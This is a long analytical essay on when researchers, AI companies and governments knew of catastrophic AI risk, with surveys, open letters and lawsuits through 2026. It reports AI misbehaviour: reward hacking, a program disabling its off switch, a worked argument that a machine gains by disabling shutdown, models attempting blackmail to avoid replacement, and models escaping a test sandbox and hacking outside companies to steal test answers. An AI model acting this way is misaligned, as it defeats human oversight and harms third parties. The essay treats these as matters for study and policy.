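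Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will, that nothing comes out of it except what people put in, and that any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

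Samuel was right that his program had no will, but Wiener's argument did not depend on its having one. The bottle factory does exactly what its programmer told it to do. The subsidiary intentions Samuel described could also be dangerous, since a programmer who sets a goal may not foresee every step the machine will work out to reach it. Still, readers in 1960 could reasonably believe Samuel, who had built the machine, over a worried mathematician. In a comment on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", and nothing that computers had done by then contradicted him.

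### Machines that design better machines

Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, explained why the danger might arrive suddenly. Good (1962) imagined people building a machine as intelligent as a small lizard, then, at many times the cost, one as intelligent as a baby. For a little more money, they could build one as intelligent as the baby Newton, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a better machine.

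I. J. Good's best-known version of the argument dates from 1965, and the filmmaker James Barrat sets it out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

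Whether there is an explosion depends on how fast the improvements get harder to find. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, and a more capable machine works proportionally faster. If the first design takes a year, the next takes 1/1.1 years, and so on. However many designs follow, the total time is at most:

1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + … = 11 years

On these assumptions, capability passes every limit within 11 years. But if each improvement is half the size of the last (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on), capability never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it started. Nobody in 1965 had evidence of which assumption was closer to the truth.

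Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and he wanted them to. He began his paper by saying that human survival depended on building one early. He added that people would then never have to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Barrat points out that people who quote Good usually leave out both remarks.

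By 1970 Good was more worried. In a passage quoted by Muehlhauser, he explained why switching off the power might not work. The machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who did not fear losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the problem and hoped that people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980. In 1998, in a biographical note that hardly anyone saw, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction".

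In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He listed human extinction among the possible results and argued that competition would keep the work going even if every government were terrified of it. He acknowledged that enthusiasts had been making such forecasts for thirty years, and that the computers of the time might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, in which case the event might never happen.

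### Three kinds of advice

In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a long warning by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms). He wrote that the products of all three could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He thought computers might be powerful enough for intelligent robots by 2030, and proposed "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies. He cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent.

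Joy's history is some evidence that the danger was hard to know about. He had designed microprocessors and a widely used version of the Unix operating system, yet until a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998 he had thought of sentient robots as science fiction. He complained that few people had publicised the earlier warnings because there was no profit in doing so. When colleagues told him that all this was already familiar, he answered, "Knowing is not a rationale for not acting".

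The article did reach people outside the field. That October, a local New Jersey newspaper carried a discussion of the "controversial cover story" (Dixon, 2000, *Manifest Technology*). But Joy also thought that a breakthrough towards self-copying molecular machines was likely within 20 years, and that such machines might destroy the biosphere. That breakthrough did not come within the 20 years. A reader in 2000 could not easily have told which of the two warnings was better founded.

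In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and would turn first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He still concluded that people should build superintelligence, with great care, "as soon as possible", because it could protect them from other dangers.

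A minister who had read all three in 2003 and was persuaded that the danger was real would still not have known what to do about it. Joy recommended stopping, Bostrom recommended moving quickly but carefully, and Vinge argued that nobody could stop.

### The wrong goal and the off switch

By 2008 these writers and a few others had worked out two ways a capable machine might do harm without malice. One is Wiener's problem of the wrong goal. Suppose a controller divides 100 units of electricity between making bottles and ventilating the workshop, and its programmer scores it only on bottles. A weak controller that tries a few settings may stop at 70 units for bottles and 30 for air. A better one finds the setting with the highest score, which is 100 and 0. The workers are worse off with the better controller, although both have the same goal. The programmer can add fresh air to the score, but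 the controller will then sacrifice something else the score leaves out, such as quiet or clean water.

The other mechanism applies even to a machine whose goal looks harmless. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal will tend to acquire resources, protect itself and keep its goal unchanged, unless its designers prevent this, because each of these helps it to succeed. His example was a chess-playing robot, which would resist being switched off because it cannot win games while it is off.

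Suppose a machine expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps running, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off before it makes any. Disabling the switch would take time in which it could have made 20 paperclips:

leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1,000 = 900

disable the switch: 1,000 − 20 = 980

A machine designed to make paperclips can make more of them by disabling its off switch, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. The same is true of a machine designed to cure patients. Rewarding the machine for being switched off does not easily solve the problem, since a large enough reward gives it a reason to get itself switched off.

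In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky stressed that such a machine could harm people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. The Singularity Institute, the small research group he had helped to found, likewise said that the likely danger was indifference, because a machine could take scarce resources that people need to live.

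The argument about the off switch applies only to a machine that plans ahead, understands that it can be switched off, and has some means of interfering. No machine in 2008 came close to meeting these conditions.

### From a bestseller to a laboratory agenda

Bostrom brought these arguments together in *Superintelligence* (2014), which reached a *New York Times* bestseller list. He added that a machine with bad goals might behave well while it was weak and turn on people only when they could no longer stop it, so good behaviour in tests would prove little. In the interview *Letter from Utopia* he gave one of his aims as drawing attention to the idea that success in AI might bring an existential risk. Magazines for general readers took up the subject, as in Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*

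In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter that thousands of people signed, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and leading AI researchers such as Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. The signatories called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and to avoid "potential pitfalls". The letter did not mention extinction, and people with differing views on superintelligence could sign it.

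The next year, researchers at Google, OpenAI and two Californian universities treated part of the worry as a set of ordinary engineering problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five, including harmful side effects and "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that loses points whenever it sees a mess might switch off its camera. The researchers deliberately avoided extreme scenarios.

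Researchers soon observed examples. In December 2016 OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing video game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but scored about 20 per cent more than human players. In 2017 researchers at the AI company DeepMind tested learning programs in tiny simulated worlds, and in one of these a program learned to disable its own off switch. Both results confirmed the theory on a very small scale, and neither program could have harmed anyone.

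### Why most researchers were not worried

By then AI researchers had a long record of failed forecasts. In 1965 the American AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that no part of the field had produced the major impact it had promised, and the government cut most of its funding for AI research. Good's deadline of 2000 passed too. Some forecasts were right. Wiener's friends had expected master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, and a machine reached that level in 1983. But chess turned out to require very little of what people mean by intelligence. A sceptic in 2005 could fairly say that people had learned from fifty years of predictions about general intelligence to ignore the next one.

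Sceptics also argued that there was nothing to study. In the 1980s the leading AI systems followed rules that experts wrote by hand. A safety programme designed for those systems would have been of little use for the neural networks that replaced them, which learn from examples. Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. Andrew Ng, one of the best-known researchers in the field, said in 2015 that fearing evil killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He also thought that the fear distracted people from real problems, such as lost jobs.

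Most expert bodies were also sceptical. In 2009 a panel of the field's main scholarly society reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, but recommended research on how complex systems behave. In 2016 a panel convened by Stanford University found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". In October 2016 the White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* explained the intelligence explosion but concluded that long-term fears about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. Newspaper readers encountered similar scepticism. Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control* reprints an article that describes Bostrom's paperclip machine.

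This is a strong case against spending heavily on the problem before about 2012, and a fair case against alarm in 2016. It is a weaker case for ignoring the arguments altogether. Ng's comparison suggests that people would have plenty of time once the danger was near, but nobody had shown that. Brooks was answering a fear of malevolence, which neither Wiener nor Omohundro had expressed.

### What researchers told the surveys

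Famous sceptics may not have spoken for their colleagues. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research institute, asked fellows of the same scholarly society when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none said within 10 years, 7.5 per cent said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent said in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni concluded that the experts did not see a threat. But he had not asked whether superintelligence would be dangerous, and "more than 25 years" could mean 2045 or 2500.

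In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked about danger directly in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey of everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. Grace's group, AI Impacts, repeated most of the questions in 2022. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide a probability of 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example of the worst.

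| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | about 4,270 |
| Replies | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) |
| Even chance of such machines by | 2061 | 2059 |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Want society to give safety research higher priority | 48% | 69% |

The surveys also quoted Stuart Russell's argument about AI pursuing the wrong goal. In 2016, 70 per cent of respondents thought it raised a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63 per cent thought working on it then was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. The typical researcher of 2016 therefore accepted that the problem was real but wanted to leave it for later. By 2022, only about 40 per cent considered work on it less valuable than work on other AI problems.

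These figures are rough guesses by people who had mostly not studied the question. About four in five of those contacted did not reply, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to respond. The wording of the questions also affected the answers a great deal. In 2016, people asked when machines could do every task gave an even chance by 2061, while those asked about every occupation gave an even chance only by 2138. In 2022, one group gave a median of 5 per cent for AI causing extinction or something similarly permanent. Another gave 10 per cent for this happening because people could not control AI, even though that is only one of the ways it could happen.

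Even so, a guess of one in twenty from the people building the technology is some reason to worry. Parfit's archer is negligent if he ought to have known that someone might be in the wood, even if he did not know.

### Where the warnings stood by 2022

| Work | Stage of knowledge | Likely audience |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Possibility | Radio listeners |
| Wiener, 1960 | Mechanism (wrong goal) | Scientists, some newspaper readers |
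| Good, 1965 | Mechanism (sudden arrival) | Computer scientists |
| Vinge, 1993 | Possibility, with a date | Engineers, magazine readers |
| Joy, 2000 | Possibility | Magazine readers |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Mechanism (a fixed goal) | A few philosophers |
| Omohundro and Yudkowsky, 2008 | Mechanism (resources and the off switch) | A small circle |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Mechanism | General readers |
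| Open letter, 2015 | Partial consensus, on research only | Researchers, newspaper readers |
| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Mechanism, in a form people could test | Machine learning researchers |

The third stage, observed evidence, began with programs like the one that played the boat game. The fourth had only partly begun by the end of 2022. In its *National AI Strategy* (2021), the British government wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk from general AI whose aims differ from people's. Most researchers who answered the 2022 survey wanted society to give safety research higher priority. But experts had not yet agreed that the danger was serious.

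### Whether a correct argument is enough

The Charney group had not clearly observed warming in 1979 either, yet 1979 is still a good date for when governments knew of the danger. So people can sometimes know of a danger from theory. But the group's theory rested on decades of measurements, and the group had looked for a flaw in it and found none.

The argument about AI has two parts. The first is that if people build a machine far more capable than themselves and get its goal slightly wrong, they may be unable to correct it. A careful reader could check most of this in 1960 and nearly all of it in 2008, without an experiment. The second is a forecast that people will build such a machine soon enough to matter. No one could check that by reasoning, and the forecasters had a poor record. Evidence came only as machines improved, when neural networks succeeded at recognising images in 2012,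 playing the board game Go in 2016 and writing fluent prose in 2020.

Even if a warning later looks sound, people at the time needed some way to tell it from unsound ones, such as the fear that molecular machines would eat the biosphere. The best sign would have been that able critics had tried and failed to refute it. Samuel tried to refute Wiener's warning in 1960 but missed the point, and hardly anyone continued their dispute. So before about 2014, specialists could know that the danger was possible, but outsiders could hardly judge how seriously to take it.

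A good objection is that this requires evidence that appears only when the danger does, as when a waste tank explodes without ever having leaked. For this reason, a duty to investigate matters more for AI than it did for climate change.

### Investigating before anyone could act

Nobody in 1970 could have made a future AI system safe, because nobody knew how people would build it, and no one has a duty to do what they do not know how to do. But Good had asked only for an association to discuss the matter, which was possible. Employing ten researchers from 1970 through 2014 at 200,000 dollars a year each, in today's money, would have cost 90 million dollars, roughly the price of one airliner. Good thought the chance of an early ultraintelligent machine might be small but the consequences enormous, and even a small chance was worth looking into at that price.

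People who fail to inquire are responsible only for what they would have found. An association founded in 1970 could probably have worked out the argument about the off switch decades before Omohundro, since it needs no data and Good already had half of it. The association could also have listed signs that the danger was getting closer, but it could not have learned how to control large neural networks, because there were none. The neglect before 2012 therefore delayed some theory and preparation, and it is hard to blame anyone for that except the leaders of the field and the agencies that funded them.

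By 2016, AI companies' own staff had published a list of problems and had software on which to study them. From then on, a company that built such systems had a duty to act on these problems as well as study them, at least by testing its products for them and making a serious effort to fix them, though it did not yet have good reason to stop building the systems.

The United States government's position in 2016 resembled its position in 1965. Its advisers had described the danger in writing, looked into it and decided that it could wait. Given what most experts were telling them, that was reasonable, provided that someone kept watching. A government that looked again in August 2022, when the second survey appeared, would have found that the median researcher still put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent and that more than two-thirds wanted safety research to have a higher priority. August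 2022 is the best date before 2023 for when governments in general should have known the danger was serious. It is too early a date for the public, because few people outside the field had heard of the survey and newspapers were still reporting a dispute between experts.

### The two delays compared

Climate science took 83 years to get from a mechanism in 1896 to an expert consensus in 1979, or 22 years if we count from 1957, when Revelle and Suess answered one of the main objections. For AI, we can count from Wiener in 1960 or Omohundro in 2008. By the end of 2022, 62 years had passed since the first and 14 since the second, without a consensus.

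The early years of delay did less damage with AI than with climate change. Some of the carbon dioxide emitted in 1960 is still warming the planet, but a computer built in 1960 adds nothing to the danger from a machine built in 2022. Apart from the lost research, almost all the risk from ignoring Wiener's warnings came from systems built in the last few years of the delay, when books had already set out the arguments and the first evidence had appeared. Most of the people who made the decisions in those years were still in charge at the start of 2023.

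## Public knowledge of AI danger, 2023 to 2026

At the start of 2023, the weakest part of the case for worrying about AI was still the forecast that somebody would soon build a machine far more capable than people. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, made many researchers reconsider that forecast, and within months several leaders of the field were warning that AI could cause human extinction.

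### A statement of one sentence

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, also signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* notes that neither the third winner, Yann LeCun of Meta, nor Meta's leaders signed.

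The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says it aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the danger seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it too. Before the statement was published in May 2023, a minister who worried about AI might have kept quiet for fear of looking foolish. Afterwards, the minister could point to signatories who included a member of the US Congress and professors at Chinese universities.

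The signatories gave no probability, date or remedy, so someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could sign as readily as someone who put it at 50. Governments were a little more specific that November, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments thereby acknowledged the danger themselves, as they had with climate change in the convention of 1992, though the Bletchley Declaration committed them to very little.

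### What 2,778 researchers answered

In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues repeated their survey of AI researchers on a larger scale, and published the results in January 2024. They wrote to people who had published the year before at six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15 per cent, replied. Taken together, the respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the 2022 survey, that date was more than a decade later.

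The answers about danger depended on the wording of the question.

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run outcome is "extremely bad" | 5% | 9% |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| Chance of the same within 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Chance of the same because people cannot control AI | 10% | 19% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If five researchers say 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 per cent, the median is 5 and the mean is about 16. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more.

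The median for an "extremely bad" outcome had also been 5 per cent in 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT therefore changed researchers' expectations about timing far more than their views of the danger. In January 2025 a panel of experts from 30 countries, led by Bengio, reported that specialists disagreed widely about loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

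### From a staged office to a real break-in

Until 2025, the observed evidence came largely from laboratory tests of chatbots and from small programs that cheated at games. Chatonsky (2026) recounts in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* that in 2025 Anthropic placed sixteen models from leading developers in a simulated company. In the company's email, the models found an executive's plan to replace them and personal information about that executive. A majority tried blackmail. This is close to Omohundro's 2008 prediction that machines would resist being switched off. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and Anthropic reported that it knew of no such case in real use.

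In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment while it was measuring their hacking skills. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to reach the internet. With stolen credentials and further flaws, they then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intruders, contained them and told the police days before OpenAI connected the break-in with its own test. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) adds that the agents hacked a second company, Modal Labs, and that Altman paused the training of OpenAI's models.

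The boat that circled a lagoon in 2016 had also found a way to score points without doing what its designers wanted. The systems in 2026, however, committed what would be a crime if a person did it, against companies that had no part in the test. Still, they were cheating in an exam, not trying to seize power, and Hugging Face stopped them without help. The break-in proves that a leading developer can lose control of its systems for a time, but no one can infer from it how likely a permanent loss of control is.

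Chatonsky points out that researchers have no reliable way to verify that a highly capable system shares its developers' aims, because the system may behave well only in the conditions they tested.

### Calls for a slower pace

On 22 October 2025, public figures from Steve Bannon to the Duke and Duchess of Sussex joined scientists in signing the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. It has gathered more than 71,000 signatures. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it, though all three had signed an earlier statement in 2023.

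Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports a poll that the institute released at the same time, in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and only 5 per cent supported the existing unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support that conclusion, because the 95 per cent could include people who have no opinion or who want both regulation and to win a race. The 64 per cent figure is better evidence, although it comes from a campaign group's poll.

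A week after OpenAI's disclosure, on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create ways of slowing AI development, but not to slow it yet. A day later the letter had 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included many of the people who know the systems best, though by a rough count that thezvi reprints they made up only about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

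Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that wants AI development to stop, complained that the letter was too soft. He thought the public could take "emerging risks" to mean hacking, while many signatories have the end of humanity in mind. The phrase is vague, so a signature is limited evidence of what any one signatory believes. Dean Ball of OpenAI was more direct, writing that he did not know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but that failing to plan for one "would be negligent".

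On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He had rejected similar proposals in 2023, when, he argued, models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* quotes him as calling the situation now "totally different". Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI, backed him within hours.

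Critics pointed out that Amodei had something to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. He agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but does not trust the industry to police itself. Governments were even less receptive. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and a Chinese newspaper called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. A government that responds this way has heard the warning, so it cannot later claim that it hadn't.

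### Hinton and Bengio on what they missed

In November 2015 *The New Yorker* reported a conversation in which Hinton said he did not expect machines to match people before 2070. He saw little hope of controlling how governments would use them. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, Hinton said "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and said he had previously thought such machines were 30 to 50 years away or more. After winning a Nobel Prize in 2024, he said he did not feel the guilt of someone who did what he knew was wrong, only the regret of someone who would do the same again in the same circumstances but fears the result.

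His ignorance about timing seems excusable because his guess was an ordinary one. In the 2016 survey, his colleagues gave an even chance of such machines by 2061. But he knew in 2015 that the danger was possible, and a danger fifty years away still needs study if the remedy may take that long to find. He has also offered what he called the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done the work if he had not, which may well be true but has no bearing on what he knew.

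Bengio has been harder on himself. In 2023 he told the BBC that he would have put safety before usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop. He has since said that he should have seen the danger much earlier. He had heard the arguments for years but pushed them away because he wanted to feel good about his research. By that account he was to blame for his ignorance, because he ignored the arguments for a reason unrelated to their merits.

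Some of this may be hindsight. A scientist who now believes in the danger will find it hard to remember how weak the case for it looked in 2015. Both men also signed that year's open letter calling for research on safe AI. Still, they could have put some of their students to work on the problem when the best students in the field wanted to work with them.

### What the sceptics dispute

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, James O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence is "a strategy for power". He says the people who warn most loudly are building the systems, and the warnings make them look indispensable. Meanwhile, he writes, software already dictates the movements of warehouse workers, police use facial recognition on protesters, and moderators in poor countries suffer trauma from filtering violent images. He adds that forecasters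 have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-20th century, and have repeatedly pushed the date back.

The harms he lists are real, and he is right to be suspicious of executives. But a warning can be true whatever the motive for giving it, and his account does not fit Hinton, who gave up his post at Google, or Bengio, who works at a university. His point about slipping dates no longer holds either. Between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved more than ten years closer, and the systems of July 2026 were not hypothetical.

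*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to treating survey answers as measurements. Repeated tosses can establish a coin's chance of landing heads, but nobody has observed a series of civilisations building superintelligence. The paper also objects to multiplying a guess of 1 per cent by an almost endless number of future people, because the product outweighs every present injustice regardless of whether the guess is sound.

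Müller and Spielkamp are right that a median that doubles when the question changes cannot support fine calculations. But, as with Parfit's archer, a duty to take care does not require a precise figure. Müller and Spielkamp also want safeguards for an uncertain future as well as for present harms, so they disagree with the people who warn of extinction mostly about priorities, and much less about whether there is a danger.

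In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman accuses the political left of treating AI as the right once treated climate change. Climate deniers said the planet was not warming, then that people were not the cause, then that it would not be so bad. AI sceptics, he writes, said the systems only imitate, then that they cannot reason, then that no serious business uses them. Bregman counters with estimates from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, of the length of programming tasks AI can complete. Measured by the time a skilled person would need, that length rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026.

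Bregman is persuasive about AI's capabilities, which many confident sceptics have misjudged. His graph, though, resembles Keeling's record of carbon dioxide, which showed that the cause of warming was growing but not how much harm would follow. The comparison with climate change also fails because oil companies paid to spread doubt about the danger of their own products, whereas AI companies are giving the warnings and most of the doubters have nothing to sell. Bregman describes the call for a moratorium as the left's form of denial, but people who want to stop a technology because it frightens them are not denying that it is dangerous.

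After the events of 2026, nobody can reasonably claim it is unknown that leading experts and developers fear a catastrophe, that advanced systems sometimes act against their developers' intentions outside the laboratory, or that no one has a reliable way to rule this out. People can still reasonably disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it might come, and whether ordinary engineering will prevent it. In terms of the four stages, there is now observed evidence, but the consensus is only that the danger deserves serious attention. In 1979 the Charney group could give governments a range for the warming and a reason for it, but AI researchers have nothing comparable to offer.

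### Leaders' warnings in court

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in the San Francisco Superior Court. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* names them as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current one.

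The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets a court forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. They argue that the companies are endangering other people's computers and creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to the public's enjoyment of its surroundings. They say they were harmed themselves because they had to divert staff and money from other work. They also cite a state law that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

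Much of their evidence comes from the defendants. Amodei in 2025 put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. Musk said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". Anthropic told American financial regulators that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses from an AI catastrophe. OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot".

These statements are very good evidence of what the companies knew, but weaker evidence that the danger is real, because an executive can be sincere and mistaken. A judge asked to forbid future conduct has to decide how likely the harm is, and the July break-in and testimony from independent experts will probably matter more to that decision than a number from an interview. The companies could reply that their leaders were speculating or exaggerating, but disowning the warnings would raise questions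 about what they have told their investors.

A judge may also decide that the question is not one for a court. A man in Hawaii sued to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI had shown that it was safe. He too quoted Altman's warnings. OpenAI answered that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. A freeze on five of the world's largest AI developers would be an extraordinary order for one state court to make, and it would not bind their foreign rivals.

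### Whether liability would silence the next warning

If plaintiffs can use a leader's warning against their company, lawyers will advise leaders to say less. The public would lose some of its best information, since outsiders cannot easily test an unreleased model. The 2023 statement might have had far fewer signatures if executives had expected it to be used against them in court.

Companies already had reasons to keep quiet before the suit. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that in June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private. The copy of "Pacing the Frontier" that akrolsmir saved (2026,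 *Pacing the Frontier*) shows that 267 of its 1,134 signatories were anonymous on the day it appeared.

Silence carries legal risks too. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Whether a company speaks therefore depends partly on which risk is greater. Suppose it expects a public warning to raise its chance of losing a billion-dollar suit from 20 to 40 per cent:

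expected cost of speaking = 0.2 × 1 billion = 200 million dollars

If there is a 50 percent chance that the warning will later be found in a company's private files, the penalty for hiding it must exceed 400 million dollars to make disclosure the better choice. At present, no company can be sure it would face such a penalty.

Courts can reduce the problem by asking what a company knew and what it did about it, without giving extra weight to the fact that it warned the public. A firm that issues a warning in 2026 about something its engineers found in 2024 has known since 2024, whether or not it speaks. American courts already follow a similar policy for repairs. If a shop mends its stairs after a customer falls, the customer generally cannot use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent, because allowing this would discourage repairs. Legislatures could protect warnings in the same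 way when the company also reports the evidence to a regulator and acts on it. A company that warns of extinction and carries on as before has a much weaker claim to protection.

### 2014, 2023 or 2026

For machine learning researchers, 2014 is the best of the three dates. *Superintelligence* set out the arguments for general readers that year, the open letter followed early in 2015, and researchers were the people best able to check whether the arguments were sound. From then on they had a duty to look into the danger, but not to leave the field. The date applies most fairly to those who ran laboratories, since a doctoral student who joined the field in 2014 could reasonably follow the lead of professors who were not worried.

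The year 2023 is also a safe date for the companies whose leaders had already discussed the danger. DeepMind's founders reportedly asked for an ethics board when Google bought their firm in January 2014. Altman joked in June 2015 that AI would probably "sort of lead to the end of the world". Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dates his work on AI's risks to 2016 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were founded later, in 2015 and 2021, so each company has known of the danger since it was founded. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, but 2023 is a safe date for Meta too, since the heads of its main rivals described the danger in public that year.

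Governments' knowledge of catastrophic AI risk dates from 2023, the year of the Bletchley Declaration. A careful government could have known from the survey published in August 2022, but knowledge is far easier to prove from the declaration, which came only fifteen months later. A state that signed it cannot claim that it first heard of the risk in 2026.

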